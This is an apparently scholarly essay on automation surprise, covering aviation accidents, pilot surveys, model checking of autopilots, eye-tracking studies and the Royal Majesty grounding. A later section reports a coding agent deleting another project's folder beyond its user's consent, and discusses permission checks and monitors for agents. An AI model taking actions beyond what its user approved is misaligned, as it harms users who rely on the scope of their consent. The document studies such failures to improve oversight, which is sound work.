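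A 3.3 degree path loses about 350 feet per nautical mile (6,076 feet multiplied by the tangent of 3.3 degrees). At 137 knots an aircraft covers about 2.3 nautical miles a minute, so it has to descend at about 800 feet per minute to follow that path. The Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) gives the same rate for the published approach at its nominal speed. The aircraft that crashed was flying faster. It began its descent 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon and crashed 8.2 miles from it roughly 45 seconds later, so its speed was a little over 200 knots. At that speed a 3.3 degree path requires 1,200 to 1,300 feet per minute, so even allowing for its speed, the aircraft was descending at more than two and a half times the rate it needed.

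The French commission considered it "quite probable" that the crew had either mistaken the mode or set the wrong value, but it did not regard the mode error as proved. The crew could have mistaken the mode by forgetting to press the button or by pressing it badly. The commission called a fault in the control unit "very improbable" but could not rule it out. Its investigators found no sign of a malfunction in this aircraft's unit, but another unit that corrupted the selected value was found in September 1992. Some later accounts, such as the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, present the mode error as fact.

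If the commission's favoured explanation is right, this was an ordinary mode error, unlike the crash at Bangalore. The autopilot followed an input that would have been correct in the other mode, rather than changing mode by itself, and the crew failed to notice the result. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) attributes part of this to the design. It says that the control seemed to make mix-ups likely, and that the symbols on the main display did not give crews the best chance of detecting them. A crew glancing at the instruments could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing. The commission asked for unambiguous units in the window and a clearer display of vertical speed. After the accident, the window was changed to show a descent at 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300".

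All this supports Norman, but the commission also found causes that no display would have removed. The two pilots had never flown together, hardly communicated and left out required calls. They had switched to a different approach procedure late, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. Neither had much experience of the A320. The captain had 162 hours on it and the co-pilot had 61. Nobody can say with confidence at which of Norman's stages they failed. They may not have looked at the window, or they may have misread "-33" as "-3.3". About 30 seconds into the descent the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, so he may have perceived something without grasping how bad it was.

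The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. France did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. The history of these systems is the best evidence here for the value of a signal. In the five years before the United States made them compulsory in 1975, American airliners under full control flew into the ground 2.8 times a year on average. The FAA lists no such accidents in 1975, two each in 1976 and 1977, one in 1978, and after that only one in 1985 and two in 1989. Other things also changed over those years, including air traffic procedures, but pilots' reports suggest that the warnings helped. In at least 35 of 64 reports of a warning between 1983 and 1991, the crew said it had prevented an accident.

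### How common surprises are, and a test of two explanations

Accidents give a distorted picture of how surprises usually end. De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and found that each had about three surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and a pilot could expect one serious enough to report only every one to three years. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and in duty periods of more than eight hours. The link with complex modes would be expected if poor mental models are to blame, but the link with long duty periods suggests that tiredness also plays a part, which the two gulfs leave out.

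De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used answers from the same survey to compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey's model is a more developed form of the complacency explanation, in which people trust a reliable system too much and stop paying attention to it. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's *sensemaking* model, people understand what they see through a frame, their current idea of what is going on, and may overlook whatever doesn't fit. When the mismatch becomes too large to overlook, they are surprised and then look for a new frame.

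De Boer and Dekker derived three differences between the models and checked them against the survey:

| Question | If complacency is right | If sensemaking is right | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce trust in the system? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, 9% a large drop |
| Who or what discovered it? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alarm, 5% a colleague |
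| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the system | 63% system malfunction, 24% wrong input, 19% lack of knowledge |

They concluded that sensemaking fitted better on all three questions. The answers about trust are the most convincing, since under the complacency model a single failure should have damaged trust. The answers to the other two questions are weak evidence. A complacent pilot can also be the first to notice that the aircraft has missed its altitude, so it isn't clear that the complacency model requires an alarm or a colleague to reveal the problem. The survey had no question on whether pilots discovered the surprise from a display or from the aircraft's behaviour, so it cannot confirm what Woods and Sarter had reported.

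The answers about causes depend heavily on interpretation. Pilots most often blamed a malfunction, but De Boer and Dekker counted this as poor understanding of the system because real malfunctions are rare in aviation. In 38 cases, pilots blamed trusting the system too much. The paper reports this as 12%, which is a share of all 315 causes listed, because each pilot could name several. As a share of the 180 surprises, it is 21%. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of surprises. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is too, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

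The survey is also a limited test in more general ways. De Boer and Hurts designed it to find out how common surprises were, and only four of its questions served for the comparison. Pilots described their own behaviour from memory, and few people are good judges of their own complacency. The statistical tests on trust and discovery checked only whether pilots' answers were spread evenly over the available options. They were not, but that doesn't show which model is right. The survey is mild evidence against complacency as the main cause of the surprises that pilots notice and remember. It gives no information about the surprises they never noticed, where complacency would do the most harm.

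Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency model, which did worse in the survey, starts from the operator's misplaced trust, whereas Norman blamed poor feedback from the machine. De Boer and Dekker list weak feedback, along with Woods and Sarter's other two conditions, as part of the tradition behind the sensemaking model. The survey results therefore fit Norman's account slightly better than the complacency model.

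But the sensemaking model also differs from Norman's, because in it expectations affect what a person perceives. A pilot who expects "-3.3" and reads "-33" as "-3.3" has failed at perceiving and interpreting together, but prediction 2 requires a judge to choose one. Eye-tracking can at least establish whether a pilot looked at the window, which a survey or an aircraft's wreckage cannot.

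## Calculating where a pilot's model and the autopilot part ways

Sarter and Woods found gaps in pilots' mental models by putting pilots in a simulator and asking them questions. A computer can find some of those gaps without a pilot. An analyst describes how the autopilot behaves and how a pilot expects it to behave, gives both descriptions the same inputs, and looks for a sequence after which they no longer match. This is a much stricter prediction than naming a gulf, because it produces a list of button presses that anyone can try.

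Both descriptions are *state machines*, which consist of the states something can be in and rules for how events move it from one state to another. A lamp with a push switch has two states, on and off, and each press moves it from one to the other. In *model checking*, a computer program applies the rules in every possible order and checks whether a required condition holds in each state it reaches. If the condition fails, the program prints the events that led to that state. As long as the number of states is finite and not too large, a model checker covers every scenario, whereas a simulator session covers only one.

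The pilot's mental model is harder to write down because nobody can observe it directly. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, used a generic model of the kind that training material is meant to teach. They wanted to know whether a design was likely to mislead people, so they didn't need to know what any particular pilot believed.

### The MD-88's altitude capture

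The example is the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Its "pitch mode" determines how the aircraft climbs. In one mode it climbs at a set vertical speed, in another at whatever rate maintains a set airspeed, and in a third it stays level. The pilot can also arm an "altitude capture", which ends the climb at a selected altitude. If the capture isn't armed, the aircraft keeps climbing.

When the aircraft gets close to the selected altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to ALT CAP, a pitch mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. It also disarms the capture, because ALT CAP is now performing it. If the pilot then selects a climbing mode, the aircraft leaves ALT CAP with the capture disarmed, and the autopilot will not stop the climb.

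The simplified pilot model leaves out ALT CAP. In it, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. Four events are enough to separate this model from the autopilot:

| Event | Pilot's model | Autopilot | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects a vertical speed | No capture | Capture not armed | Yes |
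| Pilot arms the capture | Capture active | Capture armed | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Capture active | In ALT CAP, capture disarmed | Yes |
| Pilot selects a vertical speed again | Capture active | Capture not armed | No |

The third row counts as a match because the aircraft will still level off. A mental model can leave out a mode without causing trouble, so the analyst has to check whether each difference between the two descriptions ever changes what the pilot should expect.

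The same sequence had already surprised a crew in a NASA study, in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. A controller cleared the crew to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain selected that altitude, which armed the capture. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered ALT CAP. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

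A clearer display would not have prevented the captain's input, because nobody can read a display and react in a tenth of a second. It might have helped afterwards, since the remaining climb must have taken about 12 seconds or more. The display already showed the pitch mode and whether the capture was armed. But the "armed" window also goes blank during a successful capture, so the captain would have had to read the two windows together and know what the combination meant.

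Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, wrote the two descriptions as rules for Murphi, a model checker from Stanford University. Murphi checked whether the capture is active in the pilot's model exactly when the autopilot either has it armed or is in ALT CAP. It took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer to find the sequence that ends in the overshoot. Rushby cautioned that the rules might not match the real autopilot, because he wrote them to explain the method.

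Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had earlier analysed the same problem by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. When Rushby made that change and reran the search, he found that pressing "altitude hold" during the climb would disarm the capture in the autopilot but not in the pilot's model. After he corrected this, he found that a second press of the capture button cancels the capture in the pilot's model, but an aircraft already in ALT CAP would level off anyway. He made the button inactive during ALT CAP, and the next search found no mismatch in any of the seven reachable states. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but they had not reported the problem with altitude hold.

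Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment, and many mismatches appeared. Rushby then gave the repaired autopilot a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and had the modelled pilot check it before every action. After that, none of the pilot's actions had a surprising result. The calculation matches prediction 3 (showing the work better raises detection), but it assumes that the pilot always looks at the light.

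### Degani and Heymann's test of an interface

Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, argued that how much a pilot's model may leave out depends on the task. They combined the device's state machine with the user's and set two requirements for the result. First, every change the device can make must have a counterpart in the user's model. Second, if two situations look the same to the user, the same action must not lead to outcomes that differ in a way that matters for the task.

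They applied this test to the autopilot of an unnamed modern airliner. The pilot's task was to know at every moment whether the aircraft would level off at the selected altitude. They worked out the autopilot's rules from extensive simulator flights and took the user's model from the manufacturer's training manuals.

If a pilot selects a new altitude while the aircraft is levelling off, the result depends on the altitude at which the levelling-off began. Suppose it began at 26,200 feet on the way up and the aircraft is now at 26,500. If the pilot selects 26,300, the aircraft will go to that altitude, but if the pilot selects 26,100, it will climb without limit. The interface failed because no display on board shows the altitude at which levelling-off began, so the pilot cannot tell which will happen. The manual was also wrong, since it implied that the aircraft would keep climbing in both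 cases.

Degani and colleagues supported their analysis with a pilot's report to NASA. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet was told at 26,500 feet to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already levelling off, and when the first officer selected 24,000, the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. At that rate, they had been above 27,000 feet for five minutes.

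The report shows that resetting the altitude at this point is dangerous, but it does not confirm the ambiguity the calculation revealed. An altitude of 24,000 feet was far below the point where levelling-off began, so the manual and the autopilot's actual rules both lead to an unlimited climb. A pilot who remembered the manual would have predicted the climb.

The criterion can also show which part of an interface is inadequate. A new display will help a pilot who knows that a condition matters but has no display of it. A pilot who has the display but doesn't know that the condition matters needs training. In the unnamed autopilot, both the display and the manual were inadequate, which is a problem for prediction 2, that each missed error belongs to one stage.

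Prediction 3 benefits more, because someone must decide which display is better before the test begins, and the criterion is one way to do that. But the criterion measures only whether the pilot has enough information, not how much effort that information takes to use, so the MD-88's two windows would satisfy it if the pilot had the right model.

### Mode confusion as a failure of refinement

Researchers used the term "mode confusion" for years without an exact definition. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, based theirs on *refinement*, a relation between a specification and something that implements it. A process P refines a process S if P never does anything that S rules out, and never refuses to do anything that S requires. In symbols:

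traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

A trace is a sequence of events that the process can perform. A failure is a trace paired with a set of events that the process may refuse after performing that trace.

The user's mental model takes the place of the specification. An automation surprise is possible when the machine, as the user perceives it, does not refine the mental model. The surprise is a mode confusion if it affects safety. For example, someone who dials a number expects a ringing or busy tone. A telephone that gives either tone refines this expectation, but one that itself starts ringing does not.

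The relation runs in one direction only, so users don't have to know exactly what the machine will do. Rushby's condition was stricter, because it required the two descriptions to agree exactly about the capture. Under the looser definition, though, someone who thinks the machine might do anything can never have a mode confusion, because every behaviour is consistent with what they expect. An absence of surprise is therefore poor evidence that somebody is supervising well. Prediction 5 (a vague goal defeats evaluation) describes a similar problem with goals.

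Perception is a separate part of this definition. Bredereke and Lankenau derived four causes of mode confusion from the definition's parts: wrong knowledge of the machine, a wrong idea of which aspects matter for safety, faulty observation, and faulty use of a correct model, such as a memory lapse. Faulty observation corresponds roughly to Norman's perceiving stage.

They tried the method on a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles. The second author, who knew the wheelchair well, acted as the user. Writing out what a user can see already exposed one problem, which is that the back of the chair swings outwards in a curve and the chair may brake for an obstacle behind the user's head. The automated check then found two problems that were new to them. First, a user can move the joystick twice before feeling the first response, though this hardly matters at 6 kilometres per hour. Second,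 the second author wrongly believed that the wheels always straightened when the chair stood still. A user can turn them while the chair is stationary, and may need to do so to get around a close obstacle.

### Known surprises and new ones

Campos and Harrison (2001) pointed out that Rushby's analysis and the earlier one by Leveson and Palmer were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations. Rushby knew about the overshoot before writing the pilot model, and an analyst who knows the answer can easily choose a model that leads to it. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) tried a different formal method, which tests whether operators know enough to recognise every case of misbehaviour. They also demonstrated it on a well-known problem with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine.

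The calculations revealed the surprises in the repaired MD-88 design, the wheelchair user's false belief and the ambiguity in the unnamed autopilot, so these are better evidence. They are still only forecasts of where a surprise is possible. None of these researchers tested whether users who had not helped to build the models would be surprised. The repaired MD-88 design existed only on paper, and the wheelchair result came from a single expert.

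The method also doesn't show how often a surprise will occur. An overshoot that needs one badly timed input looks the same in the results as one that would happen on every flight. Probabilistic model checking can calculate the chance of reaching a bad state, but somebody first has to supply the probability of each step, including what pilots do, and that requires watching pilots. The method doesn't predict whether an operator will notice a surprise, either. Rushby acknowledged that it does not cover excessive demands on attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model. It therefore leaves out complacency and tiredness. The results also depend on the mental model that the analyst chooses. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) still considered it a challenge to extract an accurate one from an operator.

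### Which parts of an AI agent the method could cover

The small set of permission modes in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a natural place to start. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a key cycles through them and a status bar shows the current one. Some changes are indirect. In one mode, a classifier approves actions in the user's place. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, this mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, and the agent goes back to asking the user. Starting this mode also drops some of the user's "always allow" rules, much as ALT CAP disarms the capture, although here the side effect is more checking.

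An analyst could write these rules as a state machine, but couldn't do the same for the language model that chooses the agent's actions. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", 2025) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses an agent that runs some other program and deletes protected files only if that program finishes. A procedure that could decide this for every such agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular permission system, and software that blocks every forbidden action doesn't need to predict what the agent will attempt.

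*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal checks on agents, describes a way to check an agent without predicting its language model's choices. The method assumes the language model could make any choice at each step, and a model checker explores what could follow from each one. This can show that an agent might delete a folder without asking, but not that it is likely to. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents while they run. A language model turns the user's request into structured constraints, and a solver tests the resulting graph of permissions and data flows against security policies before any action with consequences. If the action would break a policy, the system stops it and gives a counterexample.

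Such checks compare the agent with a policy, whereas Rushby compared the machine with what its operator believed. Doing the same for an agent requires a second state machine that represents the user's beliefs about what the agent may do without being asked. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, identifies a plausible belief to start with, which is that an instruction in a project file constrains the agent. Soldani calls such instructions advisory, unlike permission rules, which the software enforces. Writing "never delete files" would therefore make deletion impossible in the user's model but not in the agent's state machine, and a model checker would find the mismatch in two steps.

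*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) makes this comparison informally in its study of public incidents with coding agents. It examines the boundary people rely on when deciding whether an agent may proceed without asking again. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) comes closer to an automatic check. Its software, ConLeash, records the scope of what a user has already approved and flags any action outside it. In one replayed session, an agent working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another project. Claude Code's automatic mode approved the deletion as an ordinary file operation, but ConLeash flagged it because the user's consent covered only the first project.

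A recorded approval is easier to obtain than a pilot's mental model, but it may not match what the user thought they were approving. Even an accurate record would only help find places where an agent can act beyond what its user expects. If the agent writes faulty code in the right folder, the check won't detect the problem because the permission states still match.

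## Status displays that operators did not use

The pilot in Rushby's model checked a status light before every action. Airliners already have a similar display, a set of letter codes that show the autopilot's mode. An eye-tracker can record how often real pilots look at those codes.

### Where 747 pilots looked

In an experiment published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the main flight display, 25% at the map, and only 2.5% at the mode codes, which are part of the main display. A glance at the mode codes lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on that display.

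Even 2.5% of an hour is 90 seconds, enough for about 225 glances of that length, or one every 16 seconds, so the pilots looked at the codes fairly often. The experimenters had planted problems that would show whether the pilots took in what they saw.

Three times, once in the climb and twice in the descent, the display showed a mode that was wrong for that part of the flight, while the aircraft's behaviour did not change. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the displayed mode. Only one pilot noticed an error, and only on one of the three occasions.

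This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study counted pilots as noticing the odd code only if they expressed surprise or confusion, or intervened. A pilot who noticed the code and ignored it would have counted as a miss, even though ignoring it would have been reasonable while the aircraft was flying correctly.

Another planted problem did have consequences. The pilots had to enter a new cruise altitude, which switched the autopilot to VNAV ALT, a mode that keeps the aircraft level past the planned descent point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the twenty pilots had the aircraft in the right mode in time. Nine others looked at the mode code but did nothing, which leaves seven who apparently never looked. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were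 surprised and did not understand why it had not descended.

### Following the autopilot by other means

Björklund and colleagues (2006) measured how often pilots checked mode changes. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays, and the autopilot changed mode 418 times in all. According to Sarter, the pilots looked at the codes within ten seconds of 47% of the changes, between ten and twenty seconds after another 13%, and never after the remaining 40%.

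Pilots had ordered 247 of these changes, and the automation had made the other 171 by itself. Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference in how often pilots checked the two kinds. This fits poorly with the idea that pilots mainly miss the changes they did not order. These pilots often skipped the check after their own actions too, perhaps because they assumed they knew what they had just done.

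The crews relied little on the codes and kept track of the autopilot in other ways. In the studies Sarter reviewed, pilots preferred to watch the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude. This usually works, since an aircraft that is doing the right thing is probably in the right mode. It fails when two modes produce the same behaviour for a while. An aircraft in VNAV ALT cruises level, as it would in the correct mode, so a pilot who watches only the altitude has no warning until the descent fails to begin.

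Pilots might neglect the codes even if they did not trust the autopilot. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) describes a model by Wickens in which where people look depends on how conspicuous an indication is, how fast it changes, how much effort it takes to look there, and how much it matters to the task. Speed and altitude change constantly, but in Björklund's study the codes changed about 35 times per flight, so the model predicts that pilots will look at the codes less. Mumaw and colleagues consider the last factor, how much an indication matters to the task, the most important. It is also the only one that training can change, because the other three do not depend on the pilot.

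### What an eye-tracker leaves out

A pilot can look at a display while thinking about a radio message or a holiday. Mumaw and Billman also cite a well-known experiment in which people followed the action in a video and almost half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Pilots can also notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it, so an observer could wrongly conclude that they missed it.

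For these reasons, Mumaw and Billman treat a glance as one link in a chain that continues through awareness, understanding and anticipation to action. The chain can break in three places that matter for Norman's account:

- The pilot does not look at the code.
- The pilot looks but does not interpret it, either because the letters don't register or because the pilot doesn't know what the mode does.
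- The pilot knows what the mode does but does not compare it with the goal, in this case to start descending at the planned point.

Eye-tracking can identify the seven pilots who apparently never looked at the mode code VNAV ALT, but not where the other nine went wrong, because pilots who misunderstand the code may look at it in the same way as pilots who forget about the descent. Mumaw and Billman leave open whether these pilots were unaware of the mode or did not understand it. They recommend collecting other evidence alongside eye movements, for example by hiding the instruments and asking pilots what they showed, asking pilots to call out anything unexpected, or testing whether they know what each mode does.

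A 2001 study by Diez and colleagues used the first of these methods with five Boeing 777 pilots. When the experimenters interrupted them, the pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They could say whether some mode was engaged but not which one. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they remembered correctly. Glances at the mode codes in the 747 study were shorter than other glances by about the same amount. Many may therefore have been too brief for the pilot to take in the code, but five pilots are too few to establish that.

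This evidence gives some support to prediction 2, that each missed error belongs to one stage, because judges with an eye-tracking record could often agree that a pilot never looked at the display. They would also need the pilot's answers to tell failures of interpreting from failures of comparing.

Comparing a display with a goal may take more work than Norman's list of stages suggests. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten highly experienced pilots and found that they worked out what an indication ought to show and then checked it. For instance, a pilot descending from above the planned path expects one mode at first and another as the aircraft joins the path. A pilot without this expectation has nothing to compare the displayed mode with, and has to translate between the goal of starting down at a certain place and a display that reads "VNAV ALT". Hutchins, Hollan and Norman had this kind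 of translation in mind when they described the gulf of evaluation.

### The *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the grounding to an antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port.

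Without the antenna, the ship's GPS unit had no satellite signal and switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one using compass heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea pushing the ship sideways. The autopilot steered by it, and the ship drifted west-southwest, with the error growing by only about half a mile an hour. About 33 and a half hours passed between the first loss of signal and the grounding, according to the times in the accident report, although the NTSB says the error went undetected for more than 34 hours.

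The GPS unit signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total. From then on, its screen showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite position. These letters were much smaller than the normal status information, and the coordinates looked the same as before. The unit was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The unit also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that flag, so nothing changed on the console.

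All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters during the voyage, although they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier trips. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a chart using coordinates from the same small screen, so they must have read it about thirty times between them. After the grounding, the crew noticed the letters at once.

They may have learned on earlier trips to ignore the letters. The GPS signal had often failed for a few minutes, which the crew called "chopping". The letters appeared whenever this happened, but the map on the radar screen also jumped about, and a loud alarm usually sounded. The NTSB concluded that the officers had come to rely on the alarm. The crew noticed that the position was unreliable when the alarm sounded, but three officers and the master missed the same letters for the whole voyage when they appeared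 without it. This is only a rough comparison for prediction 1, that people miss errors far more often without a visible signal, because nobody knows how many short failures the crew had missed before.

### Checks that agreed with the error

The officers made several checks, and others should have happened automatically. All of them seemed to show that the ship was on course.

| Check | What it seemed to show | Why it did not reveal the error |
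|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the chart | Ship on its track | The coordinates came from the GPS unit |
| Map on the radar screen | Ship within 200 metres of its track | It used the same coordinates |
| Position alarm | No disagreement | It compared the GPS unit's dead reckoning with the autopilot's, and both used the same compass and speed data |
| Depth alarm | No shallow water | Its setting was 0 metres, normally used in port, instead of 3 |
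| Radar echo of the first buoy | Buoy at the expected time and place | It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away |
| Master's question about the second buoy | Officer had seen it | The officer had not seen it |

The officer who gave the false answer said he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master visited the bridge and telephoned repeatedly that evening, but he relied on the officers' answers and on a chart and map that both depended on the GPS unit. A second person adds little protection if both rely on the same information. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found a similar problem in aircraft, where the monitoring pilot's attention tended to parallel the flying pilot's instead of complementing it.

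The ship had one independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver that used radio stations on land. It was also in the chart room and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. By then the real difference must have been more than ten miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. The second officer, who had the last watch, said he did not use Loran to verify the GPS.

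The crew also had clues from outside the ship. In the two hours before the grounding, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which came from radio towers on Nantucket and are not generally visible from the proper route. Shortly before the ship ran aground, they reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He had the radar set to a range of 6 miles, and the island would have appeared at the 12-mile setting.

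He had heard the reports, so he had perceived the evidence. He may not have understood what the lights meant, or may have understood that they were unusual without concluding that the ship was in the wrong place. His excuse for the missing buoy suggests that he made what he saw and heard fit the position on the screen. The sensemaking model predicts this behavior, but it is hard to assign to any one of Norman's stages.

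### A poor display or too much trust

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, but also inadequate training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. An accident can have all these causes, so the list does not show how much of it was due to the gulf of evaluation and how much to complacency. The gulf of evaluation should apply when a display is poor or hard to read, and complacency when people could easily read a display but don't consult it.

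The 2.5% of looking time and the 40% of unchecked mode changes fit either explanation. Pilots may look at the codes so little because they trust the autopilot or because they can learn little from a glance at them. The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing are better evidence for the gulf, because they did consult the display. Their behavior doesn't rule out complacency, since a complacent pilot can still glance at a code without thinking about it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens also found that monitoring failures came partly from displays that made the automation hard to observe and partly from gaps in the pilots' knowledge of its modes.

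The letters on the GPS unit are also mixed evidence of complacency. The officers still checked the screen every hour, and tiny letters beside normal-looking coordinates were a poor way to show that the position was now a guess. But the crew could read the letters easily once they knew something was wrong. The Loran receiver is the clearest evidence of complacency. It was working in the same room where the officers plotted their positions, and comparing two sets of coordinates takes little effort. The NTSB suggested that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for more than three years.

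That reason fits the chief officer, who had served on the ship for most of its time at sea. It fits the second officer less well, because he had joined less than six weeks before the accident and had stood watch alone for only about three weeks. If he trusted the GPS too much, he probably learned to from his colleagues, since he had little experience of his own.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the radar map. It was prominent and easy to read, and the NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display" instead of using buoys and lookouts. Its clarity made a false position more convincing, as the explanation based on unreliable reports predicts. Prediction 3, that showing the work better raises detection, should therefore be limited to displays that show correct information.

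After the accident, the NTSB recommended that navigation systems compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ. It also wanted critical alarms to keep sounding until someone silences them. Such an alarm would help both an officer who overlooks small letters and one who trusts the GPS too much to check it, so its success would not show which explanation was right.

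## Programmers checking a coding agent for hidden defects

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have read the ship's true position from a second receiver in the chart room, but people checking code written by an AI agent often have no second source to compare it with. They have to create their own tests by inventing an input, working out what the program should do with it, and running the program to see whether it does.

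Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people check an agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some admitted that they kept prompting an agent and approving its actions without thinking about the content, and several noticed this only when something went wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". The researchers then ran an experiment with a coding agent whose mistakes they had planted.

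### Six tasks with planted mistakes

The 36 participants all knew basic Python; 6 rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each completed six short tasks. In each task, they asked the agent to write one function, which it put straight into the file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They also had to run tests whose contents they could not see, and could not move on until the code passed. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

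The agent's first version was correct, silently wrong or visibly wrong. Silently wrong code passed the required tests, while visibly wrong code failed them and had a comment beside the failure pointing out the problem. Participants saw each kind once in each of two rounds, and were shown their first-round results before starting the second. The order of the three kinds varied between participants.

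The experiment produced 71 usable attempts at a silent defect, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. The success rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that only touch | One class ending exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Counts each member only once overall | A member who attended two classes | 3 of 12 |
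| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Two readings for a machine, out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request listed later | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates upper and lower case again when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

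In the billing task, the program should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. For a member with one approved charge of 40 euros, the code correctly gives a total of 40. If the tester adds a cancelled charge of 25, the total correctly stays at 40. This test addresses a real risk in the task, but it cannot reveal the defect. If the tester instead adds a refund of 40, the total should be zero, but the code still gives 40. A smaller refund would also produce a wrong total, but the mistake is hard to overlook when the refund equals the charge.

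### Where the 43 failed attempts ended

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. In 40, they examined a risk connected with the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 attempts and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, at least one by reading the code and editing it by hand.

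The remaining 43 attempts ended at different points:

| How far the participant got | Attempts | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 | Any further check |
| Made a generic check | 23 | A test aimed at a particular requirement |
| Tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 | A test that could reveal this defect |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect | 5 | Recognising what the result meant |
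| Recognised the defect | 4 | A working repair |

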